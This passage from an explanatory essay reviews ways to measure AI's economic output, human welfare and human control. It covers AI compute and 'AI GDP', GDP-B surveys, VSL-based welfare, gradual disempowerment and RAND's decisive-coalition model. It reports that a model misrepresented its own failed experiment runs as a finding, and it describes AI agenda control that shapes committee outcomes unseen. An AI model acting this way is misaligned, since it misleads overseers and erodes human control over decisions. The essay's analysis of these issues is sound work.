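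A more serious worry is that the tasks resemble those AI companies train models to do. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR also tried tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so a model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in a week.

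### From electricity to AI output

Neither index shows how much work AI does in total. A model slightly better than its predecessor could have a much larger effect on the economy if it runs on ten times as many chips. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to combine the quantity and quality of AI into one estimate for the United States. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

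The estimate starts with the electricity that AI data centers use. That figure, combined with the mix of installed chips and the power each type needs, gives the number of hours the chips run. Multiplying those hours by the rental price of each type of chip gives $37 billion of spending on AI compute in 2023 and $219 billion in 2025. These totals include computing that companies do on their own chips, valued at rental prices, and computing for people who use chatbots for free, which sales figures would miss.

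Each dollar bought more computing as chips improved. Physical compute, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, grew by about 213% a year, while spending grew by 144%.

Korinek and McKelvey then adjust for quality. Little data exists on how companies divide their compute, so they assume that half goes to running models for users and half to training and research. For the first half, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They group models by benchmark performance and record the lowest price per token (a word or fragment of one) in each group. Those prices fell about 35-fold a year. But answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell about 16-fold, or 94%, a year.

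Spending on running models grew about 2.4-fold a year, and each dollar bought 16 times as much as the year before, so quality-adjusted output grew about 39-fold a year. For training, multiplying the growth in physical compute by a nearly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms gives almost ninefold growth a year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on AI compute | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
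| Physical compute, in H100 equivalents | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Quality-adjusted growth, running models | | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Quality-adjusted growth, training | | 782% | 788% |
| Quality-adjusted growth, total | | 2,290% | 2,271% |

In a shorter brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) name better algorithms as the largest cause of this growth, ahead of more data centers and better chips.

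The total growth rate in each year is the simple average of the two rates above it. Under the chain-weighting formula that the US government uses for GDP, the total would have grown about 18.5-fold a year (by 1,750%) instead of 24-fold. That is still extraordinary, but the choice of formula makes a large difference when growth is this fast.

The assumed split of compute matters too, particularly if the true split is changing. Suppose running models took 40% of compute one year and 60% the next. Output from running models would then have grown 58-fold, and growth in training would have been correspondingly slower.

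### AI as a separate economy

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure they call AI GDP. They imagine moving all AI data centers and laboratories to an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity and human labour, and exports AI services. Training a new model counts as investment, since the model will produce services later. The island also imports its chips, so they add nothing to its GDP on balance, just as imported chips add nothing to US GDP.

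For 2025, they count $110 billion of model training and $164 billion of AI services. Subtracting $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labour leaves an AI GDP of $251 billion, about equal to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Some inputs are guesses, such as the assumption that companies sell AI services for 1.5 times what the computing costs.

Much of the $251 billion goes to pay for chips that people designed and made, although the name suggests that AI created all of it by itself. Like ordinary GDP, the account doesn't subtract wear on equipment, but AI chips become outdated quickly, so the island's income after replacing them would be considerably lower.

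Korinek and McKelvey find that quality-adjusted AI GDP grew about 27-fold in 2024 and again in 2025. In 2023 dollars, it rose from $42 billion to $31 trillion, about the size of the US economy. But people bought that much AI only because it had become so cheap, so the figure overstates its value, just as pricing today's transistors at their 1949 price would overstate theirs.

### What AI would add to US growth

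Korinek and McKelvey give an upper limit for what these quality gains could have added to US growth. If all of them had passed directly into final output, growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. A rough calculation from their data, not one of their own estimates, shows how sensitive such figures are to the method.

US GDP was about $30 trillion in both 2024 and 2025, so AI GDP was 0.34% of it in the first year and 0.84% in the second. Multiplying the 2024 share by AI's quality-adjusted growth of 2,658% gives

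0.34% × 2,658% ≈ 9.1 percentage points

This values all the AI produced in 2025 at 2024 prices, which were far higher. Logarithmic growth avoids much of the problem. It is the steady rate that would give the same total increase if it compounded continuously. At ordinary speeds the difference is trivial, since growth of 3% becomes 2.96%. But AI GDP grew 27.6-fold, and ln 27.6 is only 3.32, or 332%. Multiplying that by AI's average share over the two years gives

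0.59% × 332% ≈ 2.0 percentage points

| Method for 2025 | Added to US growth |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 share × simple growth | 9.1 points |
| US government's chain-weighting formula, applied once for the year | 4.9 points |
| The same formula applied every quarter, if AI grew steadily | 2.0 points |
| Average share × logarithmic growth | 2.0 points |
| Average share × logarithmic growth, counting only model training as final output | 0.6 points |

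The last row shows the case where all AI services are intermediate inputs, like the flour in a baker's loaf, and don't improve the measured quality of anything else. That leaves only the training of new models.

An AI enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore agree on every chip, price and benchmark score, and their estimates of AI's contribution to growth could still differ 15-fold. The lower estimates are more believable because, when a price falls by 94% in a year, a method that updates prices once a year gives far too much weight to the old price.

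Korinek and McKelvey accept that mismeasured AI is not yet large enough to change headline GDP much, but they are more concerned about what happens next. Better chips and free websites mostly helped people do their work, so the number of people limited the gains. AI may replace workers, which would remove that limit. Its price might also stop falling so fast, because sellers would be competing with human wages as well as last year's models. The enormous growth in AI output could then show up in GDP quite suddenly, with little warning for a central bank or finance ministry that had watched only GDP.

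This is a good reason to measure AI output now, but we can't use it to predict when the change will come, because AI output could grow 20-fold a year for a long time while remaining useless for most jobs.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Korinek and McKelvey's adjustment treats two models with the same benchmark performance as the same product, and counts a lower price for that performance as more output. Conversable Economist objects that this measures what sellers produce, not how much buyers value it. Extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point and very little after that, so AI output can rise by 2,000% without becoming 21 times as valuable to buyers.

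Epoch has tested how well benchmark scores carry over to real work by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models tried tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch graded the work by the standards it uses for employees, so 100% would mean it could hand the task to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

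That doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to replacing a researcher, because the remaining 35% may be the hardest part and one mistake can ruin the rest of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. According to Hong and colleagues, a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the test.

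Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. Leading the index therefore did not guarantee that a model could do the work unaided.

These results come from one organisation, and the tests measure whether AI can do a task without help, though a draft that fails can still save an employee hours. Even so, the results suggest why capability can rise smoothly while its economic effect does not. When a model's score rises from 50% to 90%, someone still has to check all its work and fix the mistakes, but the last few percentage points may remove the need for that person. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt,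 and Epoch now partly automates that step.

A test like this is probably closer to Davidson's definition of takeoff than any benchmark index is, but it is slow and expensive because people have to grade the work by hand. An index can cover hundreds of models going back years, whereas Epoch's test has two rounds with six models in each.

### Who has the compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. These shares help compare the two countries' power, but a data center in Texas may serve customers in Brazil and earn profits for shareholders in Norway. Chip counts also don't show whether those customers use the compute for something valuable, such as curing diseases, or for writing spam.

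AI GDP gives only slightly more information. In Korinek and McKelvey's account for 2025, labour receives $11 billion out of $274 billion in services and training. Most of the rest goes to the owners of chips and models, who have to pay for the hardware out of it. If AI GDP became a large part of the economy, that could mean people were losing economic influence, but it could also happen in a country that taxed AI companies heavily and shared the money.

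Korinek and McKelvey want governments to track AI output partly because tax revenue may come to depend on it. Most rich countries rely on taxes on wages, which could shrink if AI replaced workers. Governments considering a tax on compute or AI services would need to know how much there was to tax, and they can't currently get that from official statistics.

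## The case for tracking human welfare

Chips, power stations and GDP matter because of what they do for people. Forecasters could therefore try to predict directly how well people will live.

Output and welfare can easily move in opposite directions. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, points out that accidents and natural disasters can raise GDP because people spend money on repairs. A free product can lower GDP by replacing one that people paid for. When people switched from paid text messages to WhatsApp, GDP recorded the phone companies' lost sales but not what users gained.

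Money also can't buy things that nobody has invented. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Trammell and Jones use this example, and Faster, Please! quotes it in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. If AI produces medicines like these antibiotics, a welfare measure should weight them heavily even if they are cheap.

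Nobody buys or sells welfare itself, so there are no prices or quantities to record. Economists have to infer it from people's survey answers or from their choices about money and risk.

### What people would accept to give up a product

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is an attempt to add the value of new and free goods to GDP. Researchers ask people how much money they would accept to go without a product for a while, and treat the answer as what the product is worth to them beyond its price.

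*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 2,885 American Facebook users. The researchers offered each user a single sum, which varied at random from $1 to $1,000, to give up Facebook for a month. Participants had a reason to answer carefully, because they knew that the researchers would carry out one choice in every 200 and would check that the person had stayed off Facebook for 30 days before paying.

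The researchers estimated that half of users would give up Facebook for a month for $42.17 or less, with a 95% confidence interval of about $33 to $54. More than a fifth turned down $1,000. At the $42.17 estimate, Facebook was worth $506 a year to the typical user. Across 202 million American users, that comes to $102 billion in 2017, or about 0.5% of GDP.

Facebook's effect on growth is harder to estimate, because the calculation needs a price for Facebook in 2003, before it existed. Economists use the price at which demand would have been zero. Doubling the typical value puts that price at $780 a year, and including Facebook then raises average annual growth from 2003 to 2017 from 1.83% to only 1.84%. A line fitted to most of the survey answers gives a price of $2,152 and growth of 1.91%, which is the estimate the researchers prefer. If they include the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers,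 the price is $8,126 and growth is 2.20%. Facebook's estimated contribution therefore ranges from 0.01 to 0.37 percentage points a year, depending on the method used to estimate the 2003 price.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked a similar question about chatbots. In March 2026, they offered 1,908 American users between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. The average user would have needed $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. For the whole country, that gives

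$124.50 × 12 months × 115 million users ≈ $172 billion a year

According to Nguyen, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase over that period came from new users.

This time nobody had to give anything up, so the answers are less reliable than those about Facebook. They also varied widely around the average. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, and if everyone valued it that much, the total would be only $16 billion. Adding up everyone's benefit requires the average, but roughly half of that average comes from the 12% of users who refused even $500. The researchers know least about these users, because they counted each refusal as $500 whether the person would have accepted $501 or $5,000.

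It also isn't clear that people would need 12 times as much money to give up AI for a year as for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think they may need more, but answers to hypothetical questions about Facebook suggested only about 10 times as much.

A deeper problem is that the survey asks each person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might want $200 to stop using a chatbot while the rest of the class kept using it, but nothing if the whole class stopped. GDP-B would count $200 for every student, even if the class as a whole was no better off. This matters most for products that people use to compete with each other, and for harmful ones that they feel unable to stop using.

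Adding up the values people place on individual products can understate what the products are worth together. Facebook users who also had Instagram wanted less money to leave Facebook, since they could still use Instagram. If both services disappeared, people would lose more than the sum of the amounts they wanted for leaving each one separately.

So far, GDP-B shows no sign of a takeoff that GDP has missed. The value of chatbots to American users rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 0.2% of GDP. Even that percentage overstates AI's relative importance, because GDP also leaves out what people would pay, beyond the price, to keep running water, bread and nearly everything else they buy.

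### Consumption, leisure, inequality and length of life

GDP-B values one product at a time. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, instead try to summarize a country's whole standard of living in one number. They imagine living as a random person in a given country, with that country's chances of being poor, working long hours or dying young. They ask what share of American consumption would make living as a random person in the United States just as attractive as living as a random person in France, for example. That share is France's welfare relative to America's.

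In the simplest version of their formula,

Lifetime welfare = life expectancy × (a constant + log of average consumption + value of leisure − inequality penalty)

The constant reflects how much people value being alive, and Jones and Klenow set it using estimates of what people will pay to lower their risk of death. The logarithm means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so an extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. For the same reason, inequality lowers the total, with a penalty equal to half the variance of the logarithm of consumption.

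They compare France and the United States around 2005.

| | France | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 67 | 100 |
| Consumption per person (US = 100) | 60 | 100 |
| Life expectancy | 80 years | 77 years |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 |
| Inequality (standard deviation of log consumption) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Welfare (US = 100) | 92 | 100 |

Longer lives, more leisure and less inequality each add about 10 points to France's score. Three extra years of life add that much because people value a year of life at several times what they consume in a year.

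Across the 13 countries with the best data, welfare has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, but the two typically differ by about 35%. GDP per person is good for distinguishing rich countries from poor ones, but it is a much less accurate measure of how far apart they are in welfare. Welfare also grew faster than income between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, at 3.1% a year compared with 2.1%. Much of the difference came from people living longer.

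In Binder's fastest-growing robot economy, factories build more factories and nobody consumes anything extra. GDP soars, but the Jones and Klenow measure does not rise until people get some of the output. The measure can also compare groups within a country. The American Economic Association's *Measuring welfare* (2026) describes a recent use of the method that found a larger welfare gap between Black and White Americans than single measures such as wealth suggest. A similar comparison could show whether AI was helping shareholders but not other people.

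But the measure counts time away from paid work as leisure or work at home, so mass unemployment would look like a gain if consumption didn't fall. It leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. It also applies one set of preferences to everyone in the world.

In the poorest countries, the formula puts such a low value on a year of life that living to 50 instead of 80 makes surprisingly little difference to measured welfare. Jones and Klenow consider this valuation extreme. If they value the lost years as an American would, poor countries fall much further behind.

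### Indices with hand-picked weights

The best-known alternative to GDP is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, life expectancy and education. It scores each from zero to one and averages the scores, much as Morris does with his four traits. The economist Martin Ravallion calls such measures "mashup indices" because their weights are arbitrary.

Even an index that weights life expectancy and income equally implies how much income a year of life is worth. Suppose the index scores life expectancy from 0 at 20 years to 1 at 85, and income from 0 at $100 a year to 1 at $75,000, using a logarithmic scale. One more year of life then adds 1/65 to the first score, and it takes 11% more income to add as much to the second. If the designers start the income scale at $1,000 instead, a year of life is worth only 7% more income, though nobody's life or preferences have changed.

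The scale's fixed maximum is a particular problem for forecasts of AI. Once a country passed $75,000 per person, further growth would not raise its score, even if its economy became ten times richer. The designers could raise the maximum, but that would again change how much income the measure treats as equal to a year of life.

Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes a general-purpose welfare index that governments could use as a warning signal, and applies it to the effects of automation. GAGI stands for Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index. It starts from the Gini coefficient G, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it:

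GAGI = (1 − G) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer prices

Each country's result is then divided by its 2010 result. Governments publish all three inputs every year, so anyone can calculate and check the index.

The formula sets how much income growth offsets a rise in inequality. If AI doubled a country's GDP per person while its Gini coefficient rose from 0.4 to 0.7, GAGI would not change, because (1 − 0.7) × 2 equals (1 − 0.4) × 1. Some people would call that a fair trade, while others would call it a disaster or a triumph. The index cannot settle the disagreement, because the weight on inequality comes from the formula and not from anything people said or did.

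Kandasamy finds that GAGI has fallen behind GDP per person in all seven G7 economies, and that the gap has widened since 2022, as AI spread. But GAGI's formula probably explains most of this. Real GDP already excludes price changes, and GAGI also divides it by consumer prices. In the United States, the rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.400 to 0.418 lowers GAGI by only 3%, while the 24.6% rise in consumer prices between January 2019 and March 2026 lowers it by a fifth.

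Kandasamy defends using both price indices on the grounds that the one used to calculate real GDP covers what a country produces, while the consumer price index covers what its households buy. That is a good reason to use consumer prices instead, but using both removes most inflation twice. Kandasamy suggests a version with a single adjustment as a future check and expects it to make little difference, but that is hard to believe given the American figures.

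The same flaw affects Kandasamy's scenarios for 2035, which are illustrations, not forecasts. In the business-as-usual scenario, prices rise by 3% a year, which would lower GAGI by nearly 3% a year even if inequality and real GDP stayed constant. A government using the index as a warning would therefore mostly be responding to inflation.

The weights in Jones and Klenow's measure have a better basis because they come partly from the risks people choose to take. The measure's use of a logarithm is still an assumption, but other economists can test it against behaviour.

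All these measures start from real GDP, real income or real consumption, whose growth reliably tracks well-being only if preferences are homothetic. Comparisons between countries also depend on the method used to track relative prices. For France and the United States, the results of two standard methods had diverged by about 18 log points between 1995 and 2024, according to Silicon Continent's *The Mismeasurement of Europe’s Productivity*. That difference, about 20%, is more than twice the gap between French and American welfare in the table above.

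### Welfare from the value of a statistical life

Trammell and Jones's method starts from the value of a statistical life (VSL) and does not use real GDP. Economists often estimate the VSL from the extra pay that workers require for dangerous jobs. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept one more death per 10,000 workers. Ten thousand of them would together receive $10 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

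Someone may pay a lot for safety either because life is very good or because they have little else to spend money on. In symbols, if W is the utility a person expects from the rest of their life and m is the marginal utility of a dollar, then

VSL = W ÷ m

The same reasoning applies to shorter periods. The value of one year of life is that year's utility divided by m, as Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, explains. Rearranging gives W = VSL × m, so

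Growth in W = growth in VSL + growth in m

Nobody can observe m, but saving behaviour gives a clue to how it changes. If the interest rate is 5%, a person can exchange a dollar today for $1.05 next year. People who are free to save and borrow will keep moving money between the two years until neither use is better than the other. Suppose that they also care 1% less about utility for each year they have to wait. A dollar next year must then be worth about 4% less to them than a dollar today. In general, m falls at the interest rate i minus the discount rate ρ, which gives

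Growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + ρ − i

This method needs no price index. If every price and wage doubled, the VSL would double too, but a dollar would be worth half as much, so W would stay the same. The method also doesn't need a list of everything that makes life better. New medicines, cleaner air and political freedom all count if they make people keener to stay alive.

In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones apply the formula to the United States from 1940 to 2024. The VSL grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars, the interest rate averaged 4.7%, and they assume a discount rate of 1%. Lifetime utility therefore grew by

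6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year

Growth of 2.3% a year over 84 years produces about a sevenfold rise, e^(0.023 × 84). Assuming instead that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rose in step with income gives a fivefold rise.

The usual methods find only about a doubling of welfare. They calculate utility from real consumption using a fixed function, such as the natural logarithm of yearly consumption divided by $1,000. When a person's consumption rises from $10,000 to $50,000, their utility rises from 2.3 to 3.9, a gain of 70%. Another hundredfold rise in consumption, to $5 million, would only slightly more than double their utility, to 8.5. On that view, explosive growth from AI would be worth surprisingly little to people who are already well off.

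Trammell and Jones suggest that the gap comes from new and better goods, which keep giving people more reasons to live. If they are right, AI that invents things could do far more for people than AI that only makes existing goods cheaper.

### How far to trust the fivefold rise

The result depends heavily on the interest rate, because an error of one percentage point a year, compounded over 84 years, changes it by a factor of 2.3. The next table assumes that the VSL rises in step with income. It starts from the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government.

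| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Treasury bill rate + 1 point (baseline) | 5.1 |
| + 2 points | 2.2 |
| + 3 points | 1.0 |
| + 4 points | 0.4 |

The baseline sets the interest rate one point above the Treasury bill rate because investors accept a low return on Treasury bills in exchange for being able to sell them easily. Nobody knows exactly how much to add. Adding a second point would reduce the fivefold gain to a 2.2-fold gain, roughly the result of the usual methods. Adding four points in total would turn the gain into a fall of more than half.

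The discount rate matters just as much. In an earlier calculation, Trammell finds that lifetime utility rose 6.7-fold by 2024 at a discount rate of zero and 36-fold at 2%. The baseline also assumes that savers can buy annuities, which pay them extra while they live in return for their savings when they die. Without annuities, the rise is 17-fold instead of sevenfold.

Evidence about the VSL is also weak. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies disagree about whether the VSL rises faster or slower than income. For 1940 to 1980, Trammell and Jones can use estimates by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who applied one method to every decade. The next figure they have is the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation uses for 2024.

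Because of that jump, estimated lifetime utility falls by about a fifth, from 8.7 times its 1940 level in 1980 to 6.9 times in 2024. The two sources probably measure the VSL differently. That is more likely than life having become worse during the decades that brought personal computers, the internet and better cancer treatment. But if a change of source can make decades of progress look like decline, the method isn't yet precise enough to show whether AI has made lives better over a few years.

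People may also have become more afraid of death without enjoying life more. Trammell and Jones mention a loss of belief in heaven, which would make people pay more to stay alive. Trammell adds that workers may once have underestimated the dangers of jobs like coal mining, or may overestimate them now.

A sudden AI boom would also cause errors, because the method relies on interest rates, which reflect what savers expect, and assumes that those expectations are right on average. If AI unexpectedly gave everyone far more of the same goods, an extra dollar would lose its value faster than interest rates had implied, and the formula would overstate the gain. The formula would understate the gain if AI unexpectedly gave people valuable new things to buy, because an extra dollar would then become more valuable. In that case, the VSL could even fall while people's lives improved.

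Trammell also tested the result for 1940 to 1980 with less favourable data. Even when he assumed that the VSL rose only half as fast as real consumption, he still found more growth than the usual method shows. This supports the claim that the usual method misses something, but gives little reason to prefer an estimate of five over three or ten.

### Better lives or more of them

The measures so far describe how well the average person lives. Adhami and colleagues ask how progress would look if more people living good lives also counted as an improvement. They take total welfare to be the number of people multiplied by each person's utility, and express its growth in terms of consumption:

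Growth in total welfare = v × population growth + growth in consumption per person

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States in 2006, a value of a statistical life of $7.4 million spread over 40 remaining years makes each year worth $185,000. Consumption was $38,000 per person, so v is about 4.9. A 1% larger population therefore counts the same as about 4.9% more consumption for everyone. In poorer countries v is lower, and it averages 2.7 across the whole sample.

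The choice of measure can change which country ranks higher. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico. But Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by only 30%, so total welfare grew faster in Mexico, by 8.6% a year compared with 4.9% in Japan. If the American value of a statistical life is only half as large as assumed, the rates are 4.8% and 4.0%, which leaves Mexico slightly ahead.

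This approach assumes that creating a life is worth as much per year as extending one. People's choices about risk give some evidence about the value of extending a life but hardly any about the value of creating one, since nobody can choose whether to be born. Adhami and colleagues treat the assumption as a natural starting point and don't claim that the total view is correct.

Philosophers have found serious problems with both views. Maximising total welfare could favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the goal is to maximise average welfare, removing people whose lives are good but below average would be an improvement.

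The choice of measure matters most for AI forecasts if incomes rise while populations shrink. Japan experienced a mild version of this in the 2010s, when its consumption per person grew by 0.4% a year but its total welfare fell by 0.3% a year because the population was declining. If AI made people rich and they had few children, forecasters using different measures of welfare could correctly predict opposite trends for the same country.

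### Can anyone forecast welfare?

A forecaster could predict the results of the GDP-B survey next July, since the question stays the same and the results arrive quickly. Longer forecasts are harder, because the survey can only cover products people already have. In 2003 nobody could have said how much money they would accept to give up Facebook, and nobody can say that now about whatever AI makes possible in the 2030s.

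Jones and Klenow's measure is better suited to forecasting because people can predict each of its parts separately. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to raise American consumption per person by 20% and life expectancy from 77 to 79 years, with no change in leisure or inequality. If a year of life is worth about five years of consumption, the extra two years raise welfare by about 14%, and the total gain is about 37% (1.2 × 1.14). A forecast of GDP alone would leave out a large part of that gain. The estimate still relies on today's preferences and real consumption, so it becomes less reliable the more AI changes what people can buy.

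The VSL method mostly works in hindsight, because it needs VSL estimates from two dates, and good ones have been decades apart. A very large change might still be detectable. If AI doubled lifetime utility in ten years, utility would grow by about 7% a year, too fast for a three-percentage-point error in the interest rate to hide. The same error could easily hide a gain of 1 or 2% a year.

According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, Trammell and Jones suggest that some of AI's benefits may appear in the value of a statistical life (VSL) even if they don't appear in GDP. But many estimates of the VSL depend on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If robots took over mining, roofing and logging, much of that data would disappear, and economists would have to rely on other evidence, such as how much people pay for safer cars.

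## The case for tracking human control

Welfare measures describe how people live now, but they are a much poorer guide to how people will live if they can no longer change course. Two countries could have the same incomes, life expectancy and hours of leisure. In the first, people could still replace the government, close a dangerous factory or stop using a technology they dislike. In the second, AI systems could run the ministries and the companies, with nobody able to change their instructions. Both countries could score the same on every measure discussed so far, even though only people in the first could do anything if things went wrong.

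This argument requires only that control protects other things people care about, though some people also value control for its own sake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future where people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost real influence over the direction of civilization. It represents human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). This number is shorthand, and its value depends on how someone chooses to assess agency. The main difficulty is finding something a statistician could count.

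### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. They say economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people have some deliberate control over them, for example through voting and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems have always needed people in order to work.

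Companies have to pay the workers they need, and those workers spend their wages on things like food and homes. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and companies have more reason to serve whoever still has money. Binder's robot economy, which has no final consumers, is the extreme case.

Culture depends on people in a similar way. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to spread less, because they are the ones who pass it on. AI systems could produce and spread ideas that do people no good. Governments also depend on people, as Binder points out. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, a check that automated forces would remove.

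Humans could lose control without anyone wanting it, because a company that replaces its managers with AI may outcompete one that doesn't. Losses of control in different areas can also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can still spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

The argument gives a reason why institutions might stop serving people, but not how far this would go. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, few of whom work, partly because pensioners vote, so deliberate control such as voting can evidently achieve a lot by itself. But those pensioners live among working adults who pay taxes and can go on strike. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people in a country where hardly anyone worked.

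### Five proposed measures

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several quantities, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. National accounts treat the earnings of an AI that does a lawyer's work as income from capital, like the rent on a building. A separate category would show how much of the economy runs without human work. The US accounts don't have one, so the closest figure is Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP, which was under 1% of US GDP in 2025. Even a large share wouldn't prove that people had lost control, since governments could tax the profits.

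Another proposed measure is the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes. Official surveys instead measure how many companies use AI at all. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites Eurostat figures showing that the share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. In those figures, a company that uses AI to transcribe meetings counts the same as one that lets AI set its prices. Anyone counting decisions would also have to work out who made them, because if a board approves 200 AI recommendations in an afternoon, its minutes will record them all as human decisions.

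Unsupervised AI spending is money that AI systems spend without a person's approval. It is easy to confuse with spending on AI, which is far better documented. National accounts record what a company bought, but not whether anyone there approved the purchase, so the data would have to come from banks, payment networks and the companies that run AI agents. The definition also needs to account for budgets, since someone who gives an agent $1,000 to spend has approved the total but none of the individual purchases.

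To measure the share of widely consumed content that people make, researchers need data on audiences and authorship. Audience figures are plentiful because publishers and platforms use them to sell advertising. Authorship is harder to establish. Software for detecting AI-written text makes mistakes, and a journalist may write an article that AI outlined and edited. The measure also leaves out AI's role in choosing what people see. Ten years ago, people made nearly everything in video feeds, but software already selected what each viewer saw.

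Kulveit and colleagues include the complexity of law because people can't easily control rules they don't understand. The data are good, since statutes are public and researchers can count their words and cross-references going back decades. But law was becoming more complicated long before AI, and AI may help people understand it. Important rules could also move out of statutes and into software, which would make the law look simpler while people were losing control of it.

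All five are proxies for human participation, but a person can take part in every decision without controlling any of them, like a clerk who stamps every form.

### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at the policy institute RAND, have tried a more direct way to measure the power to decide. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, they note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the loss of this power. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

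A coalition is decisive if its members can get what they want whatever everyone else prefers. In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three or more members who agree are a decisive coalition. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive, so this committee's minimal coalitions are the ten groups of three. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

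In their model, AI can erode human agency in three ways. People can lose their place in a decision (disenfranchisement), AI systems can gain a place in it (AI enfranchisement), or AI can determine which options reach people who still hold all the votes (agenda control).

The table works through the first two routes for an invented committee that decides by majority vote.

| Committee | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | People only | AI only |
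| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Five people and two AIs | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Three people and four AIs | 4 | 35 | 0 | 1 |

Removing two people leaves humans in charge, but fewer of them. If two AIs are added to the original five people, the people can still win a vote without any AI's support, but four of them have to agree instead of three. In the last row, the three people still have their votes, but only the AIs can decide anything without the other group's support.

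These counts treat the AIs as independent voters. If the two AIs in the third row are copies of the same model and always agree, they need only two people on their side, while their opponents need four.

Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose the five-person committee can pay for one project, and an AI assistant draws up the shortlist. Three members like a park best, then a road, then a stadium. The other two like the road best, then the stadium, then the park. If the park were on the shortlist, it would beat either alternative by three votes to two. But the assistant leaves it off, so the committee votes unanimously for the road, and the vote count doesn't show that the assistant changed the outcome.

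To catch this, an auditor has to treat drawing up the shortlist as part of the decision. Choosing the park then takes three members and the AI assistant, so the assistant belongs to every minimal coalition that could have made that choice.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, so nobody can get anything done without that group's agreement. The group need not include any AI, since a junta of five generals would qualify. A forecaster therefore has to look at who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

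This is easy to calculate for a committee with written rules but much harder for a ministry or a market, where nobody can list everyone who is able to decide something. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one AI handles. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

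A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking, or that the AI has improved. An organisation could tell the difference by planting errors in the AI's recommendations and counting how many its staff catch.

### Why democracy indices don't fill the gap

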